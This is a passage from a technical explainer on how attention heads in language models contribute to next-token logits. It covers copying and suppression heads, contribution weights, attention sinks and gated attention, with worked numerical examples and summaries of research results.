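Position 2 adds the most to the logit of $w$, but it adds almost as much to the logit of $f$. Position 3 does more than any other position to put $w$ ahead of $f$, because it lowers the logit of $f$ by more than it lowers the logit of $w$.

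Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 Small ranked the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of these sentences. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher, but its probability was only 49%. Much of the context makes some name likely without favouring either one. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels that shared part and leaves what distinguishes Mary from John.

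What the contributions explain depends on which rival token is chosen. Ferrando and colleagues compared "has" with "have" after a sentence whose subject was "report", and the contribution of "report", the word that decides the verb's number, stood out. Across several sets of sentences with a known grammatical clue, their scores ranked the clue higher than gradient methods or deleting words did. This is only indirect evidence of what the model used, because it shows agreement with a grammar rule that the model need not follow.

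The difference between the logits of the correct name and the repeated name can also rise because the repeated name's logit falls, even if an unrelated name overtakes both. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, therefore added a stricter measure, the logit of the correct name minus the larger of the logits of the repeated name and an unrelated third name.

*TPA* (2025) points out that the final softmax prevents the probability itself from being split into a simple sum of contributions. For example, if two candidates have equal logits, a contribution of 1 logit raises the first candidate's probability from 50% to 73%, but a second contribution of 1 logit raises it only to 88%. The two contributions are equal in logits, but whichever is counted first is credited with more of the increase in probability.

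### What an OV matrix writes

OV matrices are easiest to study in a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. Each source vector there is just a token's embedding, so without normalisation and position encoding, the logit is

$$z_w = \underbrace{u_w \cdot e_t}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le t} a^h(t,j)\; u_w^{\top} W_O^hW_V^h\, e_j$$

The direct path depends only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues showed that it can at most learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The head terms contain everything that depends on earlier positions.

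For each head, the product $W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$, where $W_E$ holds all the embeddings, is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $w$ and column $s$ is how much full attention to token $s$ raises the logit of $w$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head's table has 2.5 billion entries. A similar table, built from the QK matrix, gives the attention score between each pair of tokens.

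Together the two tables describe three-token patterns of the form "source ... current token, next token", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In one of their examples, a head at "K" attends back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Many other skip-trigrams copy earlier text. For example, a name like "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads at "R" attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

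The split into two tables also causes errors. Suppose a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" or "at", and full attention to "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 2 each. The head then correctly adds 1 to "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", but also adds 1 to "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". The OV table does not depend on the current token, so this head cannot favour "mind" only after "in". Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes in the weights of their small models.

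### Copying heads and how to recognise them

A copying head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. Its OV table therefore has positive numbers on the diagonal, where each entry gives a token's effect on its own logit.

Elhage and colleagues preferred to summarise a table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that the table multiplies some combination of tokens by a positive number, so those tokens as a group raise their own logits. A random table would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model clearly copied.

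The measure can mislead. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$\begin{bmatrix} 3 & -2.5 \\ 1.5 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix has two positive eigenvalues, 1.5 and 0.5, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence, but not proof, of copying on average.

In deeper models, heads no longer read raw embeddings. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three heads that contributed most to the correct name, which they call Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for the average head. In actual sentences, the Name Movers gave the correct name an average attention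 weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote along its unembedding direction.

Recent studies still use variants of these scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes one from the weights alone, while *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) runs the model on repeated random sequences and measures how much each head directly contributes to the token due next. The second paper also gives a reason not to read too much into such scores. It ranked heads by a score that combined copying with how well each head finds the earlier occurrence, then compared the top 20 with the 20 heads that mattered most in an intervention test on arithmetic. The two lists shared 7 heads in a Gemma model, 5 in a Llama model and only 2 in a Qwen model, which is close to chance.

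Dahiya and Blondin tested copying more directly in Pythia, a family of open models. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, they replaced only the value vectors that selected heads read at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had the other name there. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name in all four models tested. If a head had raised "John" for another reason, such as a general preference for names, its contribution would not have shifted this way.

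An OV matrix can do more than copy. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched the weights of six language models for 20 predefined operations without running the models. Their estimates from the weights correlated with the heads' outputs on real inputs.

### Heads that lower a token already present

Wang and colleagues also found two heads in GPT-2 Small that attended to the correct name and lowered its logit. When they flipped the sign of these heads' OV matrices and repeated the copying test, the heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

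*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, L10H7, does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, full attention to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowers most. When the head attended strongly to a token in real text, that token was among its ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except suppress predicted tokens that had already appeared, and 76.9% of its effect on the output remained.

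One theory is that training produces a head that works against the other heads because it restrains overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of L10H7 did turn GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another theory is that models first learn to copy too freely and later learn to correct this. McDougall and colleagues proposed testing this second theory on checkpoints saved during training.

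Dahiya and Blondin's results fit the second theory. Pythia models go through a period early in training when they prefer the repeated name, and the 160-million-parameter model's accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7%. Copying heads were already active by then. At that point, the head that later lowered the repeated name's logit the most gave that name less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the logit. Both the attention and the effect grew as accuracy recovered. Putting the head's final parameters into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement, depending on the model. These results show that suppression developed after copying and helped, but they don't show that copying caused it to develop.

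Suppression also occurs outside GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues saw weaker signs of it in Pythia. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) studied Llama-2 when it was told not to say a certain word, and found that the most important heads had OV matrices that lower the logit of the token they read. Some heads both raise and lower logits. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes one in a model trained on a digit-placing puzzle. The head lowers a digit's logit for every cell in a column that already contains that digit, and raises it if the digit is absent.

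### Contributions in larger models

Most of the detailed work on individual heads used GPT-2 or models of similar size. Since 2025, researchers have applied the same formula to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, often adding up the contributions of all the tokens in a passage.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of conflicting instructions and summed each instruction's direct contributions to the logit of the answer's first token. When one instruction came from the system prompt, which should take priority, and the other from the user, the system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.52% of cases. In 25.61% of cases, one instruction raised the logit and the other lowered it. Zeng interprets these opposite signs as the model detecting the conflict, but the signs alone don't establish this, since two passages can push a logit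 in different directions without the model having compared them. A single logit is also a weak target here because both instructions may raise the chosen token's logit while affecting its main rival's differently.

In a follow-up, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the contributions to change behaviour. They picked out the heads through which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's, then enlarged the system instruction's stored value vectors in those heads and shrank the user instruction's. Llama-3.1-70B's obedience to the system instruction rose from 4.9% to 92.0% on one set of prompts.

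The method edits values rather than attention weights so that, within a head, only the edited position's contribution changes. In the four-position example, halving the value at position 2 cuts its contribution from 1.00 to 0.50 and leaves the other three alone, for a total of 0.41. Halving its attention weight and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would raise the other three weights. Position 3 would then contribute −0.23 instead of −0.20, and the total would be 0.47. The method's success supports using the contributions as a rough guide to where influence enters. It is weaker evidence for their exact sizes, because boosting one instruction and suppressing the other might also work with heads chosen less carefully.

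Gema and colleagues asked whether including the OV matrix finds important heads that attention alone would miss, using questions that share no wording with the relevant sentence. For example, the sentence links Yuki to a museum called Kiasma, and the model must answer "Yuki" to a question that mentions neither. A head might attend to "Kiasma" with a weight of only 0.08 and still strongly raise the logit for "Yuki", while another with a weight of 0.30 adds nothing useful.

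Each head's score was its direct contribution to the answer from the relevant sentence, minus its average contribution from an equally long stretch elsewhere. The subtraction matters because small contributions from thousands of other tokens can add up to more than the sentence supplies. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads, by replacing their queries with average ones, lowered the answer score on Qwen3-8B from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, which looks for attention to a token identical to the output, lowered it to 0.292. Performance on simple arithmetic and recall of memorised facts stayed near normal.

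A fairer comparison keeps the subtraction and drops only the OV matrix, using attention weights in place of contributions. This narrows the gap. Disabling the heads chosen by the full score did more damage in three of the six models, the two scores performed about equally in two, and attention alone did better in Gemma-3-27B when many heads were disabled. So a head's output usually adds useful information, but much can be learned from where the head attends.

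Gema and colleagues tested whether their result was circular, since the method picks heads that raise the answer's logit and then finds that removing them lowers it. They disabled 50 heads that also contributed strongly to the answer, but mainly from outside the relevant sentence, and the score stayed near normal. They also ranked heads in two models by activation patching, which replaces one head's output at a time and measures the change in the prediction. This ranking and the one by direct contribution both favoured late layers, but their top tens shared only two heads for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. A high direct contribution therefore does not mean that a head matters by itself, even where the top-scoring heads matter as a group.

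## Why a large attention weight can carry little

In the four-position example, the position with 60% of the head's attention added almost nothing to the logit. A large weight is therefore not enough to show that the model relied on a token, although many analyses treat it as a sign of reliance, and weights are easy to extract and plot. Researchers argued over what attention weights explain before decoder-only models became standard, and part of that argument still applies.

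### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied a now-rare kind of classifier in which a recurrent network read the text in both directions and a single attention layer averaged its states to make one prediction. They compared each word's attention weight with how much the prediction changed when they left the word out, and mostly found weak correlations. They also found that, with the rest of the trained network fixed, they could often shuffle the attention weights, or search for a very different set, and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if the model would give the same answer while attending to other words, its actual attention weights don't explain the answer.

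Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a search had produced these alternative weights one example at a time, and that no model had learned to attend that way. They trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. They then gave frozen weights from different sources to a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network did better with the original weights than with uniform weights or weights from the deliberately different models, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On some of Jain and Wallace's datasets, uniform weights worked as well as learned ones, which makes those datasets a poor test of attention.

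Different attention weights can produce exactly the same output from a single head in a decoder-only model. Suppose a head reads 1,000 positions and its values have 128 entries. Its weights can vary in 999 independent ways, since they must sum to 1, but its output has only 128 numbers. At least 871 independent small changes to the weights therefore leave the output unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *On Identifiability in Transformers*.

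The weights still mean something, since they set how much the head takes from each position. The older debate cannot settle how much that matters to a prediction, because its classifiers had one attention layer directly before the output, whereas a large decoder-only model has thousands of heads across many layers.

### Three measures

The simplest measure of what a position adds to a head's output is its attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) multiplies that weight by the length of the projected value, giving $a(t,j)\,\lVert p_j\rVert$. The paper applies this measure to BERT, a bidirectional encoder. BERT's heads give much of their attention to separator tokens and punctuation, but the projected values there are short, so those tokens add little by this measure.

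Length alone can't tell whether two vectors reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each term points along the head's output $o_t$:

$$\rho(t,j) = \frac{o_t \cdot a(t,j)\,p_j}{\lVert o_t\rVert^2} = a(t,j)\;\frac{\lVert p_j\rVert}{\lVert o_t\rVert}\;\cos(o_t, p_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the projected value, and the direction of the projected value. Since the terms $a(t,j)\,p_j$ add up to $o_t$, the contribution weights add up to $o_t\cdot o_t/\lVert o_t\rVert^2 = 1$. A contribution weight can be negative, which means that the position's term has a component in the direction opposite to the output.

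Here is a head whose output is (1, 0):

| Position | Attention weight | Projected value | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | (4, 1) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | (1, 6) | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | (4, −8) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The measures rank the positions differently. Position 1 has the largest weight. Position 4 has the largest weighted length, but positions 2 and 3 cancel most of it. Position 2 accounts for most of the output that remains.

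Cunningham and Cirone also define contribution weights for a whole attention layer by replacing $o_t$ with the summed output of all heads. These weights sum to 1 over all heads and positions together, so a head that writes very little gets a small share. Attention weights don't show this difference because they sum to 1 within each head, however little that head writes.

A contribution weight measures a position's share of the attention output, which may differ from that position's effect on a prediction. Suppose a candidate token's unembedding direction is (0, 1). The four positions in the table then contribute 0, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.8 to its logit, before the final normalisation. Position 3 raises the logit more than any other position, even though its contribution weight is only 0.10. For a specific candidate token, the direct contribution to the logit is the better measure. Contribution weights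 are more useful in early and middle layers, where a head's output may still be largely unrelated to any unembedding direction.

### Testing the measures

Cunningham and Cirone compared the measures by removing tokens' contributions in four models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token in each head by averaging the measure over all later positions, then set the projected values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero. Later positions could still attend to those tokens but got nothing from them. With a good measure, removing the highest-scoring tokens should hurt predictions a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should hardly matter. They judged the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which rises as predictions get worse.

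On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. Raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying by length helped, dividing by the length of the layer's output helped slightly more, and adding direction gave the largest improvement. The ranking was similar on educational web text. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing low-scoring tokens also reduced accuracy less on several question-answering tests when the tokens were scored by contribution weights.

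These comparisons excluded attention sinks, the heavily attended tokens that add little. When Cunningham and Cirone included sinks, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately. They interpret this as a failure of attention weights to distinguish structural tokens from important ones. However, their test counts a larger rise in perplexity as evidence in favor of a measure, and by that standard attention weights had identified the tokens the models needed most. The advantage of contribution weights is therefore best established for ordinary tokens. The scores are also averaged over many reading positions, so they show which tokens matter to a text in general and are less informative about any single prediction.

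In a separate analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone asked how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear fit:

| Factors multiplied together | Tokens after the first | First token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 0.449 | 0.079 |
| Attention weight and length | 0.579 | 0.157 |
| Attention weight and direction | 0.834 | 0.611 |
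| Length and direction | 0.021 | 0.725 |

For ordinary tokens, the attention weight explains less than half of the variation in contribution weights, and direction explains most of the rest. For the first token, the attention weight explains almost none of it. All three factors together would explain all of the variation, because a contribution weight is defined as their product. The regression therefore shows which factors vary, but evidence that contribution weights are the right measure has to come from the removal tests.

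Direction also makes a head more selective than its attention pattern suggests. With the first token excluded, attention in Llama-3.1-8B had an average entropy of 2.61, equivalent to an even spread over about 14 tokens. The absolute values of the contribution weights had an average entropy of 2.27, equivalent to about 10 tokens.

### Attention sinks

The first token differs so much from the others in that table because it is usually an attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* after finding that many heads attend strongly to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token received 70.8% of attention on average, but its average contribution weight was 0.142, about a fifth of its attention weight. The gap was smaller in a 1-billion-parameter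 Llama model, where the first token received 63.2% of attention and had a contribution weight of 0.243.

Much of the gap comes from short value vectors. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the sink's value vector with a typical one from the same head in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The median ratio of the sink vector's length to the typical vector's length ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 across the models.

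A vector that short can still be the largest single term in a head's sum if its attention weight is large enough. For each head, Mudarisov and colleagues found which position most often had the greatest product of attention weight and value length. This was the sink in about 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B, but another earlier position in most heads in Llama-2-7B. So sinks add little relative to the attention they receive, but their contribution isn't small in every head.

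### What sinks are for

The most common explanation starts from the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant has no direct way to read nothing. Suppose 99 earlier positions all have a score of 0. The head would add the average of their projected values, whether or not that was useful. Now add a sink with a score of 7 and a value close to zero. It gets

$$\frac{e^7}{e^7 + 99} \approx 0.92$$

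of the attention. The other 99 positions share the remaining 0.08, and the head's output shrinks to about a twelfth of its former length.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose a related purpose for attention sinks in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions could become too similar. Attention to a sink limits this mixing.

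In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. About 46% of heads had a strong sink whether the maximum text length in training was 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. But when they excluded the first 1,024 positions from the loss, so that the model was trained to predict only with a long context, the share fell to 13.0%. Excluding the first 2,048 reduced it to 1.2%.

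Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks let some heads concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant text. Another explanation is that sinks mainly prevent too much mixing in long texts, but if they did, we would expect training on long contexts to strengthen them. The two explanations are not strictly incompatible, since a head that ignores distant text also mixes less of it in.

### How a model makes a sink

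A sink's key has to attract queries from many different tokens, and its value has to be harmless. In Llama-style models, the process starts with the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's own projected value, while heads at later positions average several. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether this difference matters. They took texts without a special start token and forced position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. They then counted the share of heads in which it became a sink:

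| Model | Normal attention | Position 16 attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Giving the first token's key the rotary encoding of a random later position had little effect, which suggests that the token's position number is not the main cause of the sink. In models that have a special start token, that token contributes separately. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to position 16, it became a sink there, but in both Llama models the ordinary token that was now first was also a strong sink.

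They also tried texts made of a single repeated token. Every value is then the same, so a position can attend widely and still get one unmixed value. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position in such a text developed the very large activations that usually accompany a sink. Inserting one different token stopped this at the positions after it. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models, but weaker and more dependent on the particular tokens in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B. This suggests that the lack of mixing matters, at least in some models, and that a position attending to itself is one way to avoid mixing.

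The large activations come from an early MLP. They are known as massive activations: a few entries of the residual stream, at a few tokens, that can reach thousands while most entries remain small. Sun and colleagues traced them to the form of MLP that Llama and many other models use, which computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them together. One of the two also goes through a nonlinear function, but for the tokens in question this function hardly changes anything. Each output entry is then quadratic in the input, and for a few entries a single direction $s$ dominates:

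$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\hat{x})^2$$

If one token's normalised vector has a component of 5 along $s$ and another's has 0.5, the MLP writes $25\lambda_k$ for the former and $0.25\lambda_k$ for the latter, a hundredfold difference. The vector of the token in first position tends to line up with $s$ because that token attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Later layers leave these values in the residual stream until one or more layers near the end add roughly their negative.

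In the layers between, normalisation turns a residual stream with massive activations into an almost constant vector. For example, dividing the residual streams (3000, 1500, 2, −1) and (2000, 1000, −3, 2) by their respective root mean squares gives about (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00) in both cases. The last two entries, which distinguished the tokens, almost disappear. Tokens with massive activations therefore produce nearly the same key in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it.

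Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in a similar way, because in some early heads they attend mostly to themselves. But a heavily attended punctuation mark may instead carry information gathered from the words before it. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, suggest identifying sinks by high attention together with a short value vector.

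Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but neither requires the other. Sun and colleagues separated them in both directions:

| Change in training | Heads with a strong sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
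| No loss on the first 1,024 positions | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

When a bounded function replaced normalisation, the first token still acted as a sink, but its key had to be distinctive in some other way. When the loss excluded early positions, activations became ten times larger, but most of the sinks disappeared.

GPT-2 makes its sink differently again. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, started from the fact that its queries include a learned constant $b_Q$, which splits the match between query and key into two parts:

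$$q_t\cdot k_j = (W_Q\hat{x}_t)\cdot k_j + b_Q\cdot k_j$$

The second part depends only on position $j$, so it raises or lowers that position's score by the same amount for every query position. GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to each embedding, and its first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations. The key matrices map these to keys that match $b_Q$.

In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, position 1 received an average attention weight of 0.563 from the second half of the text in layers 4 to 11. Setting the query constant $b_Q$ to zero reduced this to 0.251, and giving position 1 the position vector of position 2 reduced it to 0.017. Removing the first token's embedding had almost no effect. But many models with strong sinks have no query constant, and many have no learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces sinks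 in all architectures, so a method that removes them from one model may fail on another.

### Idle or active?

If a sink's value were exactly zero, the sink would do nothing except scale down the rest of the head's output. Fu and colleagues write this as

$$o_t \approx \big(1 - a(t,1)\big)\sum_{j>1}\tilde{a}(t,j)\,p_j$$

where $\tilde{a}(t,j)$ are the weights of the other positions, rescaled to sum to 1. The factor $1 - a(t,1)$ works like a volume control that the head can set separately for each reading position. In the example with 99 other positions, it is 0.08.

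Fu and colleagues tested this by setting the first token's value to zero after the model had processed the prompt. When they did so only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average, Qwen3-8B's average over nine tests hardly changed (70.36 before and 70.38 after). They described the loss from doing so in all heads as negligible, but Qwen3-8B's average fell to 64.10, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 75.42 to 50.27. Qwen3-14B lost much less, going from 66.91 to 65.90. The first token's value therefore seems to contribute almost nothing in the strongest sink heads, though it can matter a good deal in other heads.

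Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks also actively subtract from the combined contribution of ordinary tokens, whose many small attention weights would otherwise add up along a shared direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink's projected value had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens averaged about +0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same opposition between the sink and other tokens in the value vectors of their five models, with median similarities between −0.1 and −0.2.

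Suppose the ordinary tokens' projected values average (1, 0), the sink's is (−0.05, 0.2), and the sink gets 90% of the attention. The head's output is

$$0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.9\,(-0.05, 0.2) = (0.055, 0.18)$$

If the sink's value were zero, the output would be (0.1, 0), which comes entirely from the other tokens. The sink's actual value cancels almost half of their contribution along the shared direction, but it also adds 0.18 in another direction. If the sink received 95% of the attention, it would cancel nearly all of the other tokens' contribution along the shared direction.

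Because of this geometry, the output in this example is shortest when the sink gets about 92% of the attention, with a length of 0.187 compared with 0.206 at 100%. Cunningham and Cirone observed the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference is small here, and its size in a real head depends on the lengths and angles.

One experiment tested whether the sink's value matters by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor decreased, so the model did use these short vectors. This is good evidence that the sink is not completely idle, but weaker evidence that the model depends on cancellation, because shrinking the vector also removes the part that does not oppose the other tokens. That part is nearly the same in every text, and later layers may have learned to rely on it as a constant. Removing only the opposing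 component would separate the two possibilities.

The two sets of results are more compatible than the competing descriptions suggest. Fu and colleagues found no loss when they changed the heads that attend most to the sink, while both teams found a loss when they changed all heads in most or all layers. In the heads that use a sink most, its main effect is probably to scale down the rest of the output. The sink's own small vector also matters, in heads that nobody has yet mapped in detail.

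### Learned sinks and gates

If sinks exist because a head needs a way to stay quiet, giving heads a more direct way should make them unnecessary. One method adds a learned number $b^h$ to the softmax for each head:

$$a(t,j) = \frac{\exp s(t,j)}{\exp b^h + \sum_{i\le t}\exp s(t,i)}$$

The extra term in DeepSeek-V4's softmax is of this kind, and Fu and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-oss has one too. The term takes attention away from the real tokens but has no value vector. Even with this term, the first token in DeepSeek-V4 receives substantial attention.

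The formula for direct contributions stays the same with a learned sink, and contribution weights still sum to 1 because they compare each term with the actual output. Only the treatment of constants changes. If the values include a bias, a head adds $W_O b_V$ multiplied by the total attention weight on real tokens, instead of the full vector at every position.

A gate works on the output of the head instead. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each entry of the averaged value by a number between 0 and 1:

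$$o_t^h = W_O^h\Big(g_t^h \odot \sum_{j\le t} a^h(t,j)\,v_j^h\Big), \qquad g_t^h = \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_g^h\hat{x}_t)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $W_g^h$ is a learned matrix. Each head's gate depends on the vector at the reading position, so it can be open at one position and nearly closed at the next.

Qiu and colleagues tried many versions in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters. The average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with the version above, but several other gates left much of the sink in place:

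| Gate | Attention to first token | Average gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – | 6.026 |
| One number per entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 0.116 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 0.172 | 5.792 |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 0.271 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values, set by the source position | 29.7% | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| Learned gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 0.335 | 5.917 |
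| Gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 0.653 | 5.900 |

The gates that nearly remove sinks can close a particular head at a particular reading position. A gate on the values can't do this, because it changes what position $j$ supplies to every later position. A gate that never goes below 0.5 can't close a head, and it left the sink almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models. Gates computed from the current state reduced the share of heads with a strong sink from 46.0% to 6.4% when there was one gate for each head, and to 4.5% when there was one for each entry. Gates that didn't depend on the current state left the share between 31% and 44%.

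These results strongly support the idea that sinks serve as improvised gates. They also suggest that models don't need a sink's subtraction, since a gate can only shrink a vector and the gated models predict text at least as well as the others. The gated models may do the subtraction somewhere else, though.

Every gate in the table improved perplexity, including those that left most of the sink in place, so we can't conclude that the sinks themselves had been limiting the models. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinear step that a gate inserts between $W_V$ and $W_O$. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, gated and ungated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens after training at that length (79.77 and 79.50). When the team extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65.

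Alibaba has since used gated attention in Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, according to Fu and colleagues. Llama 2, Llama 3 and the Qwen models up to Qwen3 have neither gates nor learned sink terms, so results about first-token attention in those models may not hold for gated ones.

For tracing contributions, a gate adds one factor to the formula. Writing $\operatorname{diag}(g_t^h)$ for the matrix with the gate's numbers on its diagonal,

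$$c_w^h(j) = a^h(t,j)\;u_w^{\top}W_O^h\,\operatorname{diag}(g_t^h)\,W_V^h\,\hat{x}_j$$

When the gate is one number per head, it scales all of the head's contributions equally, so their ranking within the head doesn't change. If the gate is near zero, a head can give a token 90% of its attention and add almost nothing, even if the token's value vector is long. Attention maps from gated models look cleaner without the sink, but they still don't show how much a head adds to the residual stream.

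A gate with one number per entry can even change the sign of a contribution. Suppose a head's values have two entries, where each unit of the first raises the logit of $w$ by 1 and each unit of the second lowers it by 1. Without a gate, a source position with the value (3, 2) would contribute $3 - 2 = 1$ at full attention. With a gate of (0.1, 0.9), it contributes $0.3 - 1.8 = -1.5$. The head's effective OV matrix then depends on the reading position, so a single table computed from the weights can't describe what the head writes.

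The differences between a gate's entries matter in practice. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) examined the main patterns of variation across positions in the attention output of a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters. On a standardised measure, patterns closely aligned with sink attention kept 74.0% of their strength after the gate, compared with 94.5% for weakly aligned ones. Replacing each gate's entries with their average raised these figures to 95.7% and 99.0%. An analyst who uses only a head's average gate value would therefore miss most of this selective effect, and should apply the full gate at position $t$ before computing contributions.

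## How earlier tokens act by changing the attention weights

Direct contributions are calculated with the attention weights held fixed, but the tokens also determine those weights. A head's weights at $t$ sum to one, so raising the score of one token's key lowers the weights on the other tokens. The query at $t$ determines which keys score highly, and it depends on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream at $t$, including information from earlier tokens. A token can therefore change a head's output even if the head copies nothing from it.

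### Competition between scores

Suppose the score of position $j$ rises slightly while the values and the other scores stay the same. The softmax gives position $j$ more weight and takes that weight from the other positions in proportion to what they had:

$$\frac{\partial a(t,j)}{\partial s(t,j)} = a(t,j)\big(1 - a(t,j)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial a(t,i)}{\partial s(t,j)} = -a(t,i)\,a(t,j) \quad (i \ne j)$$

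Multiplying each change in weight by the matching projected value and adding up gives the change in the head's output:

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial s(t,j)} = a(t,j)\,p_j - a(t,j)\sum_{i\le t} a(t,i)\,p_i = a(t,j)\,(p_j - o_t)$$

More attention to position $j$ raises the logit of $w$ only if the projected value there has a larger component along $u_w$ than the head's current output has. In the four-position example, that output was 0.91:

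| Position | Attention weight | Projected value along $u_w$ | Direct contribution | Effect per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.486 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 | +0.773 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −2.0 | −0.20 | −0.291 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | +0.005 |

Position 1 adds 0.06 to the logit through its value, but increasing the attention to it lowers the logit, because most of the extra attention is taken from position 2. Position 4 contributes almost as much as position 1, but changing its score barely changes the logit, because its projected value is close to the head's current output.

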